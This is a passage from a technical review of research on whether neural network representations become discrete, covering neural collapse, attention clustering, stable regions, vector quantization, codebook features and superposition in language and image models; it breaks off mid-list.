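Discreteness depends on the sigmoid as much as on the noise. The sigmoid's output changes noticeably only for inputs between about −5 and 5, so strong noise leaves only the two extremes distinguishable. Weak noise would allow several distinguishable levels. An unbounded unit could stay continuous by making its signal much larger than the noise.

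*NASH* (2018) treats semantic hashing as a rate-distortion problem, so the compression pressure is an actual limit on bits. But the designers chose the noise and the sigmoid to get binary codes, so the discreteness is largely imposed. Ten binary units can also sort documents into 1,024 groups without any single unit representing a topic.

### Neural collapse

Networks that classify images form tight clusters without added noise. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies every training example correctly. They named the result neural collapse. It has four parts, all concerning the last layer before the output:

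- The activations for examples of one class shrink towards their average.
- The class averages become equally long and equally far apart in angle, measured from their common center. With three classes the angle is 120°, and with ten it is about 96°.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's choice becomes the class with the nearest average.

Correct classification does not require such tight clusters, because each example only has to fall on the right side of a boundary. The unconstrained features model, which *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) applies to language models, helps explain the clusters. The model assumes that training can set every activation vector freely, and it adds a penalty on squared length to the classification loss.

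Suppose training replaces the vectors of all the cat pictures with their average. With the output weights fixed, the loss for the label "cat" is a convex function of the vector, meaning that the loss at the average vector is never higher than the average loss at the original vectors, so the total loss cannot rise. The replacement also lowers the length penalty unless the vectors were already identical. The best solution therefore gives every cat picture the same vector.

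The penalty makes examples merge, and the labels determine which ones. If the target were a continuous quantity, such as temperature, then by the same argument the penalty would merge only pictures with the same temperature, leaving a continuous range of vectors. The clusters also do not fully generalize. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a standard network that had collapsed on its training images did not collapse in the same way on new ones. In several settings, more collapse in training was associated with worse performance on new data.

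Language models lack the usual conditions for collapse. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) treated each possible next token as a class and trained 230 small models on simple children's stories. The models had 29,233 classes but at most 1,024 dimensions, and some tokens were far more common than others. The same context could also have different labels. For example, a comma followed "Once upon a time" only three-quarters of the time. Larger models and longer training brought the activations closer to collapse on some measures, which correlated with better predictions. But the output weights did not line up more closely with the class averages.

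Part of this trend may come from how Wu and Papyan measured it. Their score for the spread within classes divides by an extra power of the distance between class averages, so it depends on the scale of the activations. Abrahao found that the same extra division had created a false trend with model size in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. Abrahao instead measured shares of the total variance in 14 larger models, again grouping activations by the next token. In all but one model, variation among contexts with the same next token made up 79–91% of the total, and differences between broad categories of token made up 4–12%.

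Abrahao also proved that some of this spread is unavoidable. Take a category of two tokens, such as "he" and "she", that are equally likely overall. If the context helps the model choose between them, the spread D of the activations within the category must satisfy

D ≥ 4I/R²

where I is the information that the context gives about the choice, in natural units, and R is a limit on how far apart the two tokens' output weights can be. If the context says nothing about the choice, I is zero and the activations can collapse. The more the context matters, the further apart they must lie. A more general form of this bound, applied to the variation that separates the two tokens, held for all 286 pairs that Abrahao tested, though the typical variation was 21 times the minimum.

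Language models don't reduce each next token to a single point, because prediction requires them to keep information about the context. The remaining variation could still consist of many smaller clusters rather than being continuous, and measuring the share of variance would not reveal them.

Discrete outputs can also create boundaries in data that had none. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) argues that the standard loss for predicting tokens rewards sharp divisions between them, even when the tokens stand for a continuous quantity. Written numbers may show a related effect. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found that a smooth measure of distance fitted the spacing of numbers in six models' activations less well than one with an extra gap where the number of digits changes, as between 99 and 100. Only the notation changes abruptly there, so the boundary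 probably comes from the written form.

### Tokens that cluster under attention

Another route to clusters involves no labels or training at all. Language models are usually transformers, whose self-attention layers update each token's vector by adding a weighted mixture of the vectors in the same text. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, studied a simplified version in which depth acts like time:

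dxᵢ/dt = Σ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i, and Pᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. The matrix V determines what each token contributes to the mixture. For each token i, the attention weights are positive and add up to 1.

Repeated mixing tends to group the tokens, but V affects the shape of the groups. Geshkovski and colleagues rescaled the vectors, which otherwise tend to grow without limit, and proved the following under certain conditions on the attention weights. If V leaves vectors unchanged, the tokens end at the corners of a many-sided shape from almost every starting arrangement, and there are far fewer corners than tokens. If V stretches vectors most in one direction, the tokens approach at most three parallel planes (or their equivalents in higher dimensions). These tokens are discrete in one direction but can still vary continuously in the others.

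*Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproves a conjecture about models that generate text, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The conjecture was that if V stretches each direction by a different positive amount, the tokens almost always end in at most two clusters, at opposite ends of the most stretched direction. But a later token is pulled both by earlier tokens and by its own contribution, and the two pulls can balance away from those ends. In one two-token example, 38% of 20,000 random starts ended at such a point. Yi also constructed three tokens that settle in three stable clusters, at least 90° apart.

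These clusters form spontaneously, without a loss or codebook that forces them to, but they are a poor model of concept formation. They group the tokens of one text rather than examples of a category across many texts. They also don't come from a limit on information, because the equation describes a smooth, reversible process. At any finite depth, the final vectors still determine the original ones exactly.

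The theorems of Geshkovski and colleagues also assume the same weights at every layer and omit the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) found that these layers and attention interact in complicated ways in three small language models. According to the paper, the feed-forward layers are not expected to force all tokens into one state.

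### Stable regions in language models

Trained language models nevertheless respond to some continuous changes in steps. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and updates. For each of two prompts, they recorded the last token's vector after the first layer, then moved gradually from one vector to the other. At each point along the way, they ran the rest of the model and measured how far its final activations had moved.

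For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "was in", the final activations barely changed at first, jumped near a boundary, and then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the activations changed almost evenly throughout. Janiak and colleagues infer that similar prompts share a stable region, in which small changes hardly affect the output.

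They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. Untrained models changed almost evenly, while larger models and those trained for longer showed sharper jumps. If a shortage of neurons caused the jumps, we might expect larger models to have gentler ones, although larger models may also store more features. Several other model families behaved similarly, but Google's Gemma did not.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced these steps in GPT-2 Large, an older language model. Each layer flattened the stable stretches a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. Holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference, but holding the feed-forward outputs fixed removed the steps completely. The theorems about attention leave out the feed-forward layers, so they don't explain stable regions, at least in this model.

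A sudden jump in the model's response also does not show that its activations form clusters. A thermostat switches at one temperature even if the temperature varies continuously around that point. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing separate groups. They moved along circles through pairs of activations and measured how much the next few layers stretched each part of the circle. Activations from real text lay in areas of low stretching, or basins, separated by barriers. Artificial activations with similar statistics usually shared one basin.

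In Llama, a model family from Meta, English, Chinese and Greek text occupied separate basins. Finlayson and colleagues pushed activations from English text towards the Chinese basin, sizing each push to land at the basin's center. On text unlike that used to tune the method, 78% of the next tokens were Chinese, compared with 75% for the best push of a fixed size. The basins help predict an intervention's effect, but only slightly better than a simpler method does.

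The languages are separate in the training data, so their basins need not come from compression. Barriers also appeared between randomly chosen activations, which suggests that there are very many basins rather than a short list of concepts. Finlayson and colleagues expect the pattern to be more complicated for very similar activations, which may lie along a continuous surface.

A shortage of dimensions could still contribute. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the features' directions overlap and each active feature slightly disturbs the others. To compute with these features, the network has to suppress small disturbances while responding to real signals. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested the resulting prediction that a model should react more readily to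 a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push split between the directions of two features.

Researchers built candidate directions from pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as gender, and measured how far an activation had to turn before the output changed substantially. They summarised the result with an exponent p, which is 2 if the model treats single directions and mixtures alike and higher if it favours single directions. Across six models, p was about 2.3 for the candidate directions and about 2 for random ones.

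This result fits the theory, but the effect is small. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's formula, an exponent of 2.3 means an even mixture of two equally effective directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. They note that nobody knows the models' true feature directions, so the test cannot settle whether this kind of error correction occurs. Varying the number of dimensions while keeping the features the same would test compression more directly, but they did not do this.

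### Attractors in place of rounding

Some researchers design the network itself to settle into separate states. An attractor is a state that nearby states move towards, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. *Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics* (Nam, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) uses attractors to avoid quantization, which rounds a vector to an entry in a fixed list. The model divides a continuous space into basins, each with an attractor that corresponds to a sequence of symbols. An input starts the system somewhere in the space, and the dynamics carry it to one of these attractors.

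Nam and colleagues present their work as deriving discreteness rather than assuming it, and they write in their revised abstract that the model learns its symbols without predefined building blocks. In the original workshop abstract, they made a weaker claim, that imposing structure on the symbols can produce a matching structure in the continuous space. In both versions, they chose dynamics that settle into separate attractor states and linked those states to symbols. But attractors can also form a continuous line or ring.

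The workshop abstract compares the model to an information bottleneck because settling into a basin keeps an input's symbolic content and loses its finer detail. The separate attractors cause this loss, so the model illustrates how discrete states can compress information rather than how compression produces them.

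## What happens when a network is forced to use a discrete code?

Vector quantization makes a representation discrete by replacing each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a finite list of vectors called codes. The discreteness is imposed, but experiments can still show whether the codes match categories that nobody supplied and how much a network must change to work with them.

### How vector quantization works

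*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). An encoder turns the input into one or more vectors, a quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest of K codes, and a decoder reconstructs the input from those codes. Each choice of code carries at most log₂ K bits, which limits the layer's rate in a way that an ordinary continuous layer's is not.

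Suppose that the codes are just the numbers 0 and 4, and that the encoder outputs 2.5. Training then involves four operations:

1. Nearest code: 2.5 is closer to 4 than to 0, so the decoder receives 4.
2. Straight-through gradient: a tiny change to 2.5 would not change which code is nearest, so the true gradient is zero and can't guide the encoder. Training instead copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output, as if the quantizer were absent. If a smaller number would have improved the reconstruction, the encoder's output falls. Once it drops below 2, the nearest code is 0.
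3. Codebook update: the copied gradient bypasses the codes, so a separate loss, (2.5 − 4)² = 2.25, pulls the code 4 towards 2.5. Some later systems instead set each code to a running average of the outputs nearest to it.
4. Commitment loss: the same squared distance, multiplied by a constant (0.25 in the original experiments), pulls the encoder's output towards the code. Without it, the outputs could keep growing faster than the codes can follow.

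The commitment loss directly trains the encoder to produce vectors close to the codes, so any clusters in the encoder's outputs before quantization are partly imposed by this loss.

A code that is never the nearest one receives no updates, so it may stay unused while a few others represent all the data, a problem called codebook collapse. Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, found that English speech used only 56.6% of the 640 codes in one speech network and 24.2% in a multilingual one, though other languages might use more of the multilingual network's codes. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, revive unused codes by moving them to the vectors that the current codes fit worst. The number of codes in use therefore depends on the training method as well as the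 data, and is a poor measure of how many categories a network has found.

### Do speech codes match phonemes?

Speech is a good test because its sound varies continuously, but linguists describe it with a short list of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words such as "pat" and "bat". Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on recordings without transcripts. It encoded each second of sound, or 16,000 samples, as 25 codes from a set of 128, which carry at most 25 × 7 = 175 bits. They labelled each code with the phoneme that most often accompanied it. These labels were right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common of the 41 phonemes.

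Training used no phoneme labels, so this is good evidence that a tight code can pick up categories that nobody supplied. The match is far from complete, but the score may understate it because, as van den Oord and colleagues point out, a code's meaning could depend on the codes before it.

How well discrete codes match phonemes also depends on the training task. *A Comparison of Discrete Latent Variable Models for Speech Representation Learning* (Zhou, 2020) found that codes from a network trained to predict context were better for recognising phonemes than codes from a VQ-VAE, which reconstructs the sound, even though both networks used quantization.

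Researchers also have to choose the number of codes. *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?* (2022) reports only a limited match between codes and phonemes with 20 codes but a clear one with 50, just above the number of phonemes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025) used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the vectors of existing speech networks into 125 or more groups. Many groups corresponded mainly to one phoneme, and similar vowels tended to fall into the same groups.

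Other results suggest that codes represent something finer than phonemes. Abdullah and colleagues found that each phoneme corresponded to its own mixture of codes rather than a single code, and that phonemes with similar pronunciations had similar mixtures. Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, also found phonemes split across codes in Mimi, a system that compresses speech for language models. In the first of Mimi's eight codebooks, a code's most common phoneme accounted for 89% of its uses on average, but each phoneme was spread over about six codes. Mimi encoded several phonemes with almost entirely different codes in two different sentences.

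Saloev and colleagues conclude that the codes represent allophones, the variants of a phoneme that occur in different contexts, such as the "p" sounds in "pin" and "spin". Their evidence fits this but does not establish it, because each code covers 80 milliseconds, about the length of an average phoneme, and so often includes part of a neighbouring sound. With only two sentences, the codes might differ only because the neighbouring sounds did.

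If the codes do represent allophones, quantization may not have created those categories. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) found that allophones already form subclusters within each phoneme in a speech network's continuous features. A codebook with enough entries could give these subclusters separate codes.

### Distinctions that codes miss

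A codebook can also lose a real category. In Mandarin and Yorùbá, the pitch of a syllable distinguishes words, so tone is as much a category as a vowel is. In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) trained probes to identify vowels and tones before and after quantization. The table gives the probes' F1 scores.

| Representation | Mandarin vowels | Mandarin tones | Yorùbá vowels | Yorùbá tones |
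|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vectors | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 500 k-means codes | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 50 codes, then 450 for what they leave over | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

A limited code keeps the largest differences between vectors, which may not be the ones that matter to speakers. Osakuade and King suggest that changing the vowel moves the vectors much further than changing the tone, so most of the codes go to distinguishing vowels. Rate-distortion theory predicts something similar, since widely spread groups split before tight ones. Even 10,000 codes did not fully restore the tones. With 500 codes in total, subtracting the vowel's code and clustering the remainder kept more of the tones than clustering once, probably because tone accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation.

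The split between what codes keep and what they discard is not clean either. In *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, Yeh and Tang (2024) found plenty of information about the speaker in one speech network's codes, and plenty about phonemes in what the codes left out.

Codes for images can be harder still to interpret. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, studied an agent that plays a survival game and represents each screen as a combination of codes from a list of 512. They used heatmaps to find the parts of the screen linked to each code, then cropped and compared them. A few codes fairly consistently corresponded to grass, water or stone. For most codes, the crops were hardly more alike than random ones.

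Eaton and colleagues' explanation is that the decoder always rebuilds the whole screen from many codes together, so nothing requires each object to have its own code. The code for several days of weather had the same problem, since no single bit described one day. However, the heatmaps were blank in 90% of cases, so the method may have missed some meaningful codes.

### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added a codebook, usually of 10,000 codes, to each attention head, each feed-forward layer or both in trained transformers. Each codebook replaces the output of its head or layer with the sum of the k codes closest to that output in direction. Each code is either present at a fixed strength or absent. They then retrained the whole network on its original task, with an extra loss that kept the chosen codes close to the activations they replaced.

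Choosing one code from 10,000 conveys about 14 bits, and choosing eight conveys about 91. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits. The whole network is less limited because every attention head has its own codebook. A layer with 16 heads and eight codes per head can pass on about 1,450 bits, and the residual stream adds up the outputs of all the layers.

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes correspond to known categories by using a finite-state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states. Theirs had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each could lead to ten others with equal probability. A small transformer received sequences of states one digit at a time, so that 18, 00, 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and predicted the next digit. Doing this well required identifying which digits formed a state and which states could follow it.

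With k set to 1 throughout the network, many codes in the feed-forward layers were active only on the second digit of a particular state. Tamkin and colleagues compared each of these codes with the neuron that best identified the same state, with the neuron's threshold set to catch the same share of the state's appearances. When a code was active, its state was present 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Other codes represented a state and the digit after it. There were 686 such combinations but only 128 neurons in a layer, so the codes separated features that the neurons could represent only in superposition.

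Tamkin and colleagues then swapped the active codes in the feed-forward layers for those of another state. The network's predictions shifted most of the way to those for the new state. When they swapped the codes for a state and its following digit, the predictions became almost identical to the new ones. Changing a single feed-forward layer, or all the attention layers, had much less effect. These codes therefore match a category we can describe and have the predicted effect on behavior. Few features do both so clearly.

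But the categories came from the data, since a machine with exactly 100 states had generated it. The network with the clear state codes also performed worse than the original, making legal moves only 64% of the time instead of 97%. Allowing 128 codes at once raised this to 96%, as did restricting the codebooks to the attention heads.

Codes that covered several states became more common in later layers. States that shared a code tended to lead to similar predictions, so the network had merged inputs much as the information bottleneck would. The last feed-forward layer had not run out of codes, since it used only 247 of its 10,000, although training may have had difficulty reaching the unused ones.

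### The cost in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also retrained two language models, one on children's stories and one on Wikipedia articles. The table shows the loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

| Codebooks | Stories, 21 million parameters | Wikipedia, 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | 2.41 |
| Attention heads, 8 codes each | 1.66 | 2.74 |
| Attention heads, 64 codes each | – | 2.55 |
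| Feed-forward layers, 100 codes each | 1.57 | 3.03 |
| Feed-forward layers in 16 parts, 64 codes per part | – | 2.57 |

A model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks had a loss of 2.72 on Wikipedia. Limiting each attention head of the larger model to eight codes therefore raised the loss about as much as replacing it with a model less than half its size, even though the feed-forward layers remained continuous.

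Some codes matched months, names beginning with "B" or mentions of fire. Activating the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned it from 7.5% to 95%. Codes also identified simple text patterns with over 30% higher precision than the best neurons, but Tamkin and colleagues had first picked out codes that looked interpretable. These examples show that meaningful codes exist but don't establish how common they are. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises the method for relying mainly on qualitative evidence, altering the network and slowing it down.

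### Was the discrete code there beforehand?

The most informative result about whether discreteness arises spontaneously is a failure. Tamkin and colleagues froze the original network and trained only the codebooks, either on the network's task or to copy its activations. They also trained a network with codebooks from a random start. All these versions had codebooks only on the attention heads. The table gives the percentage of tokens predicted correctly or, for the state machine, the percentage of moves that were legal.

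| Version | Stories | State machine | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | 59 | 97 | 51 |
| Trained network, retrained with codebooks | 58 | 96 | 46 |
| Frozen network, codebooks trained on the task | 47 | 58 | 31 |
| Frozen network, codebooks trained to copy activations | 52 | 43 | 28 |
| Random start, trained with codebooks | 56 | 52 | 39 |

If the original attention heads had already produced sums of a few fixed vectors, a good codebook could have copied them with little loss. The large drop is therefore evidence that they didn't. It also means that, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network's codes describe a new network. They are weak evidence about the units of the original one.

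The original network must still have distinguished the states somehow, because it made legal moves 97% of the time. The retrained network also did much better than the one that started from random weights, so it probably reused much of what the original had learned. Most likely, the network already had the information about states, and retraining moved it into a discrete format.

The failure does not rule out every kind of discrete structure. A head might combine more on-off features than the codebook allowed, or use separate categories whose strength varies. Small copying errors could also build up over 24 layers. The codebooks may also have been poor. On the stories, the codebooks trained to copy activations predicted tokens better than those trained directly on the task, which suggests that the task-trained codebooks were far from the best available. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune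 these versions exhaustively.

### Do the codes match concepts in larger models?

Later studies apply codebooks to models many times larger, but most do not make the model use the codes in its own computation. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, trained a codebook to predict a frozen model's later activations from its earlier ones. The decoder also received the unquantized vectors, so the codes did not have to contain all the information needed for the prediction.

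To test the codes, the researchers found the word that mattered most to the model's classification of a text and removed the direction of that word's code from the vector for the whole text. They then measured how much a probe's accuracy fell. On film reviews, it fell by 93% for RoBERTa, a small language model, but by only 13% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On news articles, it fell by 86% for RoBERTa and 1.6% for Llama. For Llama, removing directions found by ordinary clustering had a larger effect on all three sets of texts.

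Size may not explain the difference, because the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa for each task but only prompted Llama. Fine-tuning could have concentrated the relevant information in a few directions. Yu and colleagues got a somewhat better result for Llama with a codebook fitted to a single layer. Removing a code's direction changed classification confidence by 0.03 to 0.12, at least twice as much as with k-means. For RoBERTa, the two methods were about equal, with changes of 0.47 to 0.73. Codes fitted to larger models therefore capture something relevant to the task, but neither study found the near-perfect match and control seen with the state machine.

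Some codes also keep mixed meanings. *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) describes an arithmetic model with 30 codes. One code was used for a single subtask 94% of the time and appeared at only one digit position. Another appeared at all five positions, and its most common subtask made up just 24% of its uses. A single code per position also seems to be too few for language. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) reports that a language model with one codebook performed significantly worse when limited to one code at a time. Allowing several codes at a time restored performance but made the codes less clear.

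The largest of these systems, described in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026), is a language model with 8.9 billion parameters trained to predict "concepts" as well as tokens. Each concept is the average of the vectors for a fixed number of consecutive tokens, and the model learns codebooks for these averages, as did its forerunner in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026). The new model reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, a somewhat smaller conventional model, after 51.3% as many tokens. But it is never forced to use a single code, because it predicts a weighted mixture of codes and its target is the original average rather than the nearest code. Because the spans have a fixed length, a concept can also begin or end in the middle of a phrase.

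## When a network is short of room, does it mix unrelated concepts or merge related ones?

A codebook limits how many bits a layer can pass on, but an ordinary network is more likely to run short of neurons. Researchers disagree about what happens then. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network packs unrelated features into overlapping directions, so one neuron might respond to both cats and cars because the two rarely appear together. Another view is that a small network keeps fewer, broader concepts, such as one neuron that responds to all kinds of car. A shortage of neurons would sort inputs into categories if networks merge related concepts, but would only make their categories harder to find if they mix unrelated ones.

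### Superposition in a toy model

*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated this packing in a network small enough to analyze by hand. The input x is a list of feature values. A matrix W compresses the list into fewer numbers, and the network then tries to reproduce the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

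Suppose that the network has to store two equally important features in a single number. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value when active is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network could give the features opposite directions, so that it stores x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, the stored number is 0.8. The network outputs 0.8 for x₁, and ReLU turns the −0.8 for x₂ into 0, so both are correct.
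- If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.3, the stored number is 0.5. The network outputs 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two original values.

The total squared error is therefore twice the square of the smaller value. For two random numbers between 0 and 1, that square averages 1/6. Both features are active p² of the time, so the average squared error is p²/3.

Alternatively, the network could store x₁ exactly and always guess the mean of x₂, which is p/2. The cost is then the variance of x₂, or p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is cheaper when

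p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which means p < 4/7.

At p = 0.1, sharing costs 0.003 and storing only one feature costs 0.031. Importance matters too. If errors in x₂ count a tenth as much as errors in x₁, the same calculation favours sharing only when p is below 0.16. (Training can also adjust the sizes of the weights and constants, which makes sharing cheaper and raises both thresholds.)

Each arrangement's loss changes smoothly with p, but the better arrangement switches abruptly at the point where the two losses are equal. *Toy Models of Superposition* found similar switches in trained networks and called them phase changes. An abrupt switch doesn't make the code discrete, because the shared number can still take any value from −1 to 1.

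### When the same model merges features

The features in this example are independent, so one can't be predicted from the other, and merging them has no advantage. Suppose instead that they always appear together, as a car's wheels and headlights usually do, though their strengths still vary independently. The network can then give both features the same direction and reproduce each as the average of the two. The table compares the errors, with the values for p = 0.1 in brackets.

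| Arrangement | Independent features | Features that always appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | p²/3 (0.003) | p/3 (0.033) |
| Same direction | p/3 − p²/4 (0.031) | p/12 (0.008) |
| Only one stored | p/3 − p²/4 (0.031) | p/3 − p²/4 (0.031) |

A network does best to place rare, independent features in opposite directions and to merge features that appear together, so a shortage of room can have either effect, depending on the data. In a less extreme case than merging, the word-compressing network of Prieto and colleagues gave related features related directions, arranging the months in a ring.

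### Polysemantic neurons and effective features

A polysemantic neuron, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, does not by itself show that the network is short of room. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) lists several other causes of polysemanticity. For example, the features may not line up with individual neurons. In a layer with two neurons, if two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own neuron. Noise during training can also lead a network to store features redundantly across several neurons.

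Bereska and colleagues therefore measure superposition without relying on what single neurons respond to. They use a sparse autoencoder to split a layer's activations into features, then work out the share sᵢ of the total activation that belongs to each feature. The effective number of features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ.

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, F is about 3.4, because the last two account for less of the layer's activity. The amount of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In a layer with two neurons, it would be 2 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons, so some interference is unavoidable.

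In toy models, where the true features are known, the measure correlated strongly with the amount of superposition (r = 0.94). In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, it stayed at or below 1, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to inputs that were not sparse. That explanation fits the toy model, where superposition helps only if features are rare enough.

Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, increased the number of effective features when the network had plenty of room for a simple task, but reduced it when the task was complex or the network was small. The reduction could come from merging features or from dropping some altogether. The measure also depends on the sparse autoencoder, and it counts features without showing whether those that share a neuron are related.

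### Smaller networks with coarser concepts

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, which he had helped to produce. That evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Leiphone's Chinese-language account of the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, traces the mistake to the algorithm researchers had used to generate the image that most strongly activated each neuron. The training set contained so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata kept the generated images closer to real ones and also examined what pushed the activation below zero. He found that the neuron responded to V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat, while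 round shapes had the opposite effect. Flames and jets are neither cats nor cars, so they support the new label better than a property shared by cats and cars would on its own.

InceptionV1's last layer had seemed even more tangled, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training images stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons can't fully explain the original tangle.

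Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. All were broadly interpretable, but the smaller ones had coarser concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron that covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds.

A harsher test cut one layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. Nothing could bypass this layer, so the later layers received only the output of those ten neurons. According to Leiphone, all ten were still interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered many kinds of circle.

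These experiments are especially relevant because they directly vary how much room the network has. Their results resemble the hierarchies in rate-distortion theory, where a tighter code loses fine distinctions before coarse ones, although that theory limits bits rather than neurons. The experiments are weaker evidence that features are discrete, because the angle of a curve varies continuously and a neuron that covers many angles need not be simply on or off.

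A network may also retain the finer distinction even when its individual neurons are interpretable. Ten neurons that each respond to a broad range of shapes could still encode the exact angle of a curve in their combined activity, just as three kinds of receptor in the eye can distinguish many colors. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

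Unlike the image classifier, the toy model also receives its features as input and only has to store them. If two kinds of car never appeared in the same picture, the toy model could store them in opposite directions without adding error, while merging them would lose the difference. InceptionV1 has to compute from the pixels whether a car is a convertible or a van, which takes neurons. A small network might merge the two because it can't compute the difference, even if it would have room to store the result.

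### Neurons that branch out

Recursive generalization, proposed by Cammarata, could explain why so many neurons respond to several things even if they don't mix arbitrary concepts. In this account, a neuron starts by responding to one thing, extends to similar cases during training, and then extends from those to others. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call it polysemantic.

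This explanation may be too flexible, because a long enough chain can connect almost anything. One example in Leiphone's account runs from rapeseed flowers through yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields to broccoli. Following a neuron through training partly guards against this, since the intermediate steps should appear in order. A stricter test would be to predict the next branch before it appears.

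Cammarata roughly estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Each neuron in this kind of model multiplies two weighted sums of its input, so its activation can be strongly positive for some texts and strongly negative for others.

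Counting the poles separately makes the estimate less informative about superposition. In the toy example, the stored number was positive for one feature and negative for an unrelated one. Each pole represented only one feature, so this method would count a clear case of superposition as two single-feature poles. To rule out such cases, one would need to check whether a neuron's two poles are related, as V shapes and round shapes are.

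The estimate is far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from the networks.

### What single neurons contribute

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea in more detail in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, choosing them afresh each time the model ran, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

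They also traced what drove each neuron and how later parts of the model used its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that dominated. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways, including:

- Detection: a model that read the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
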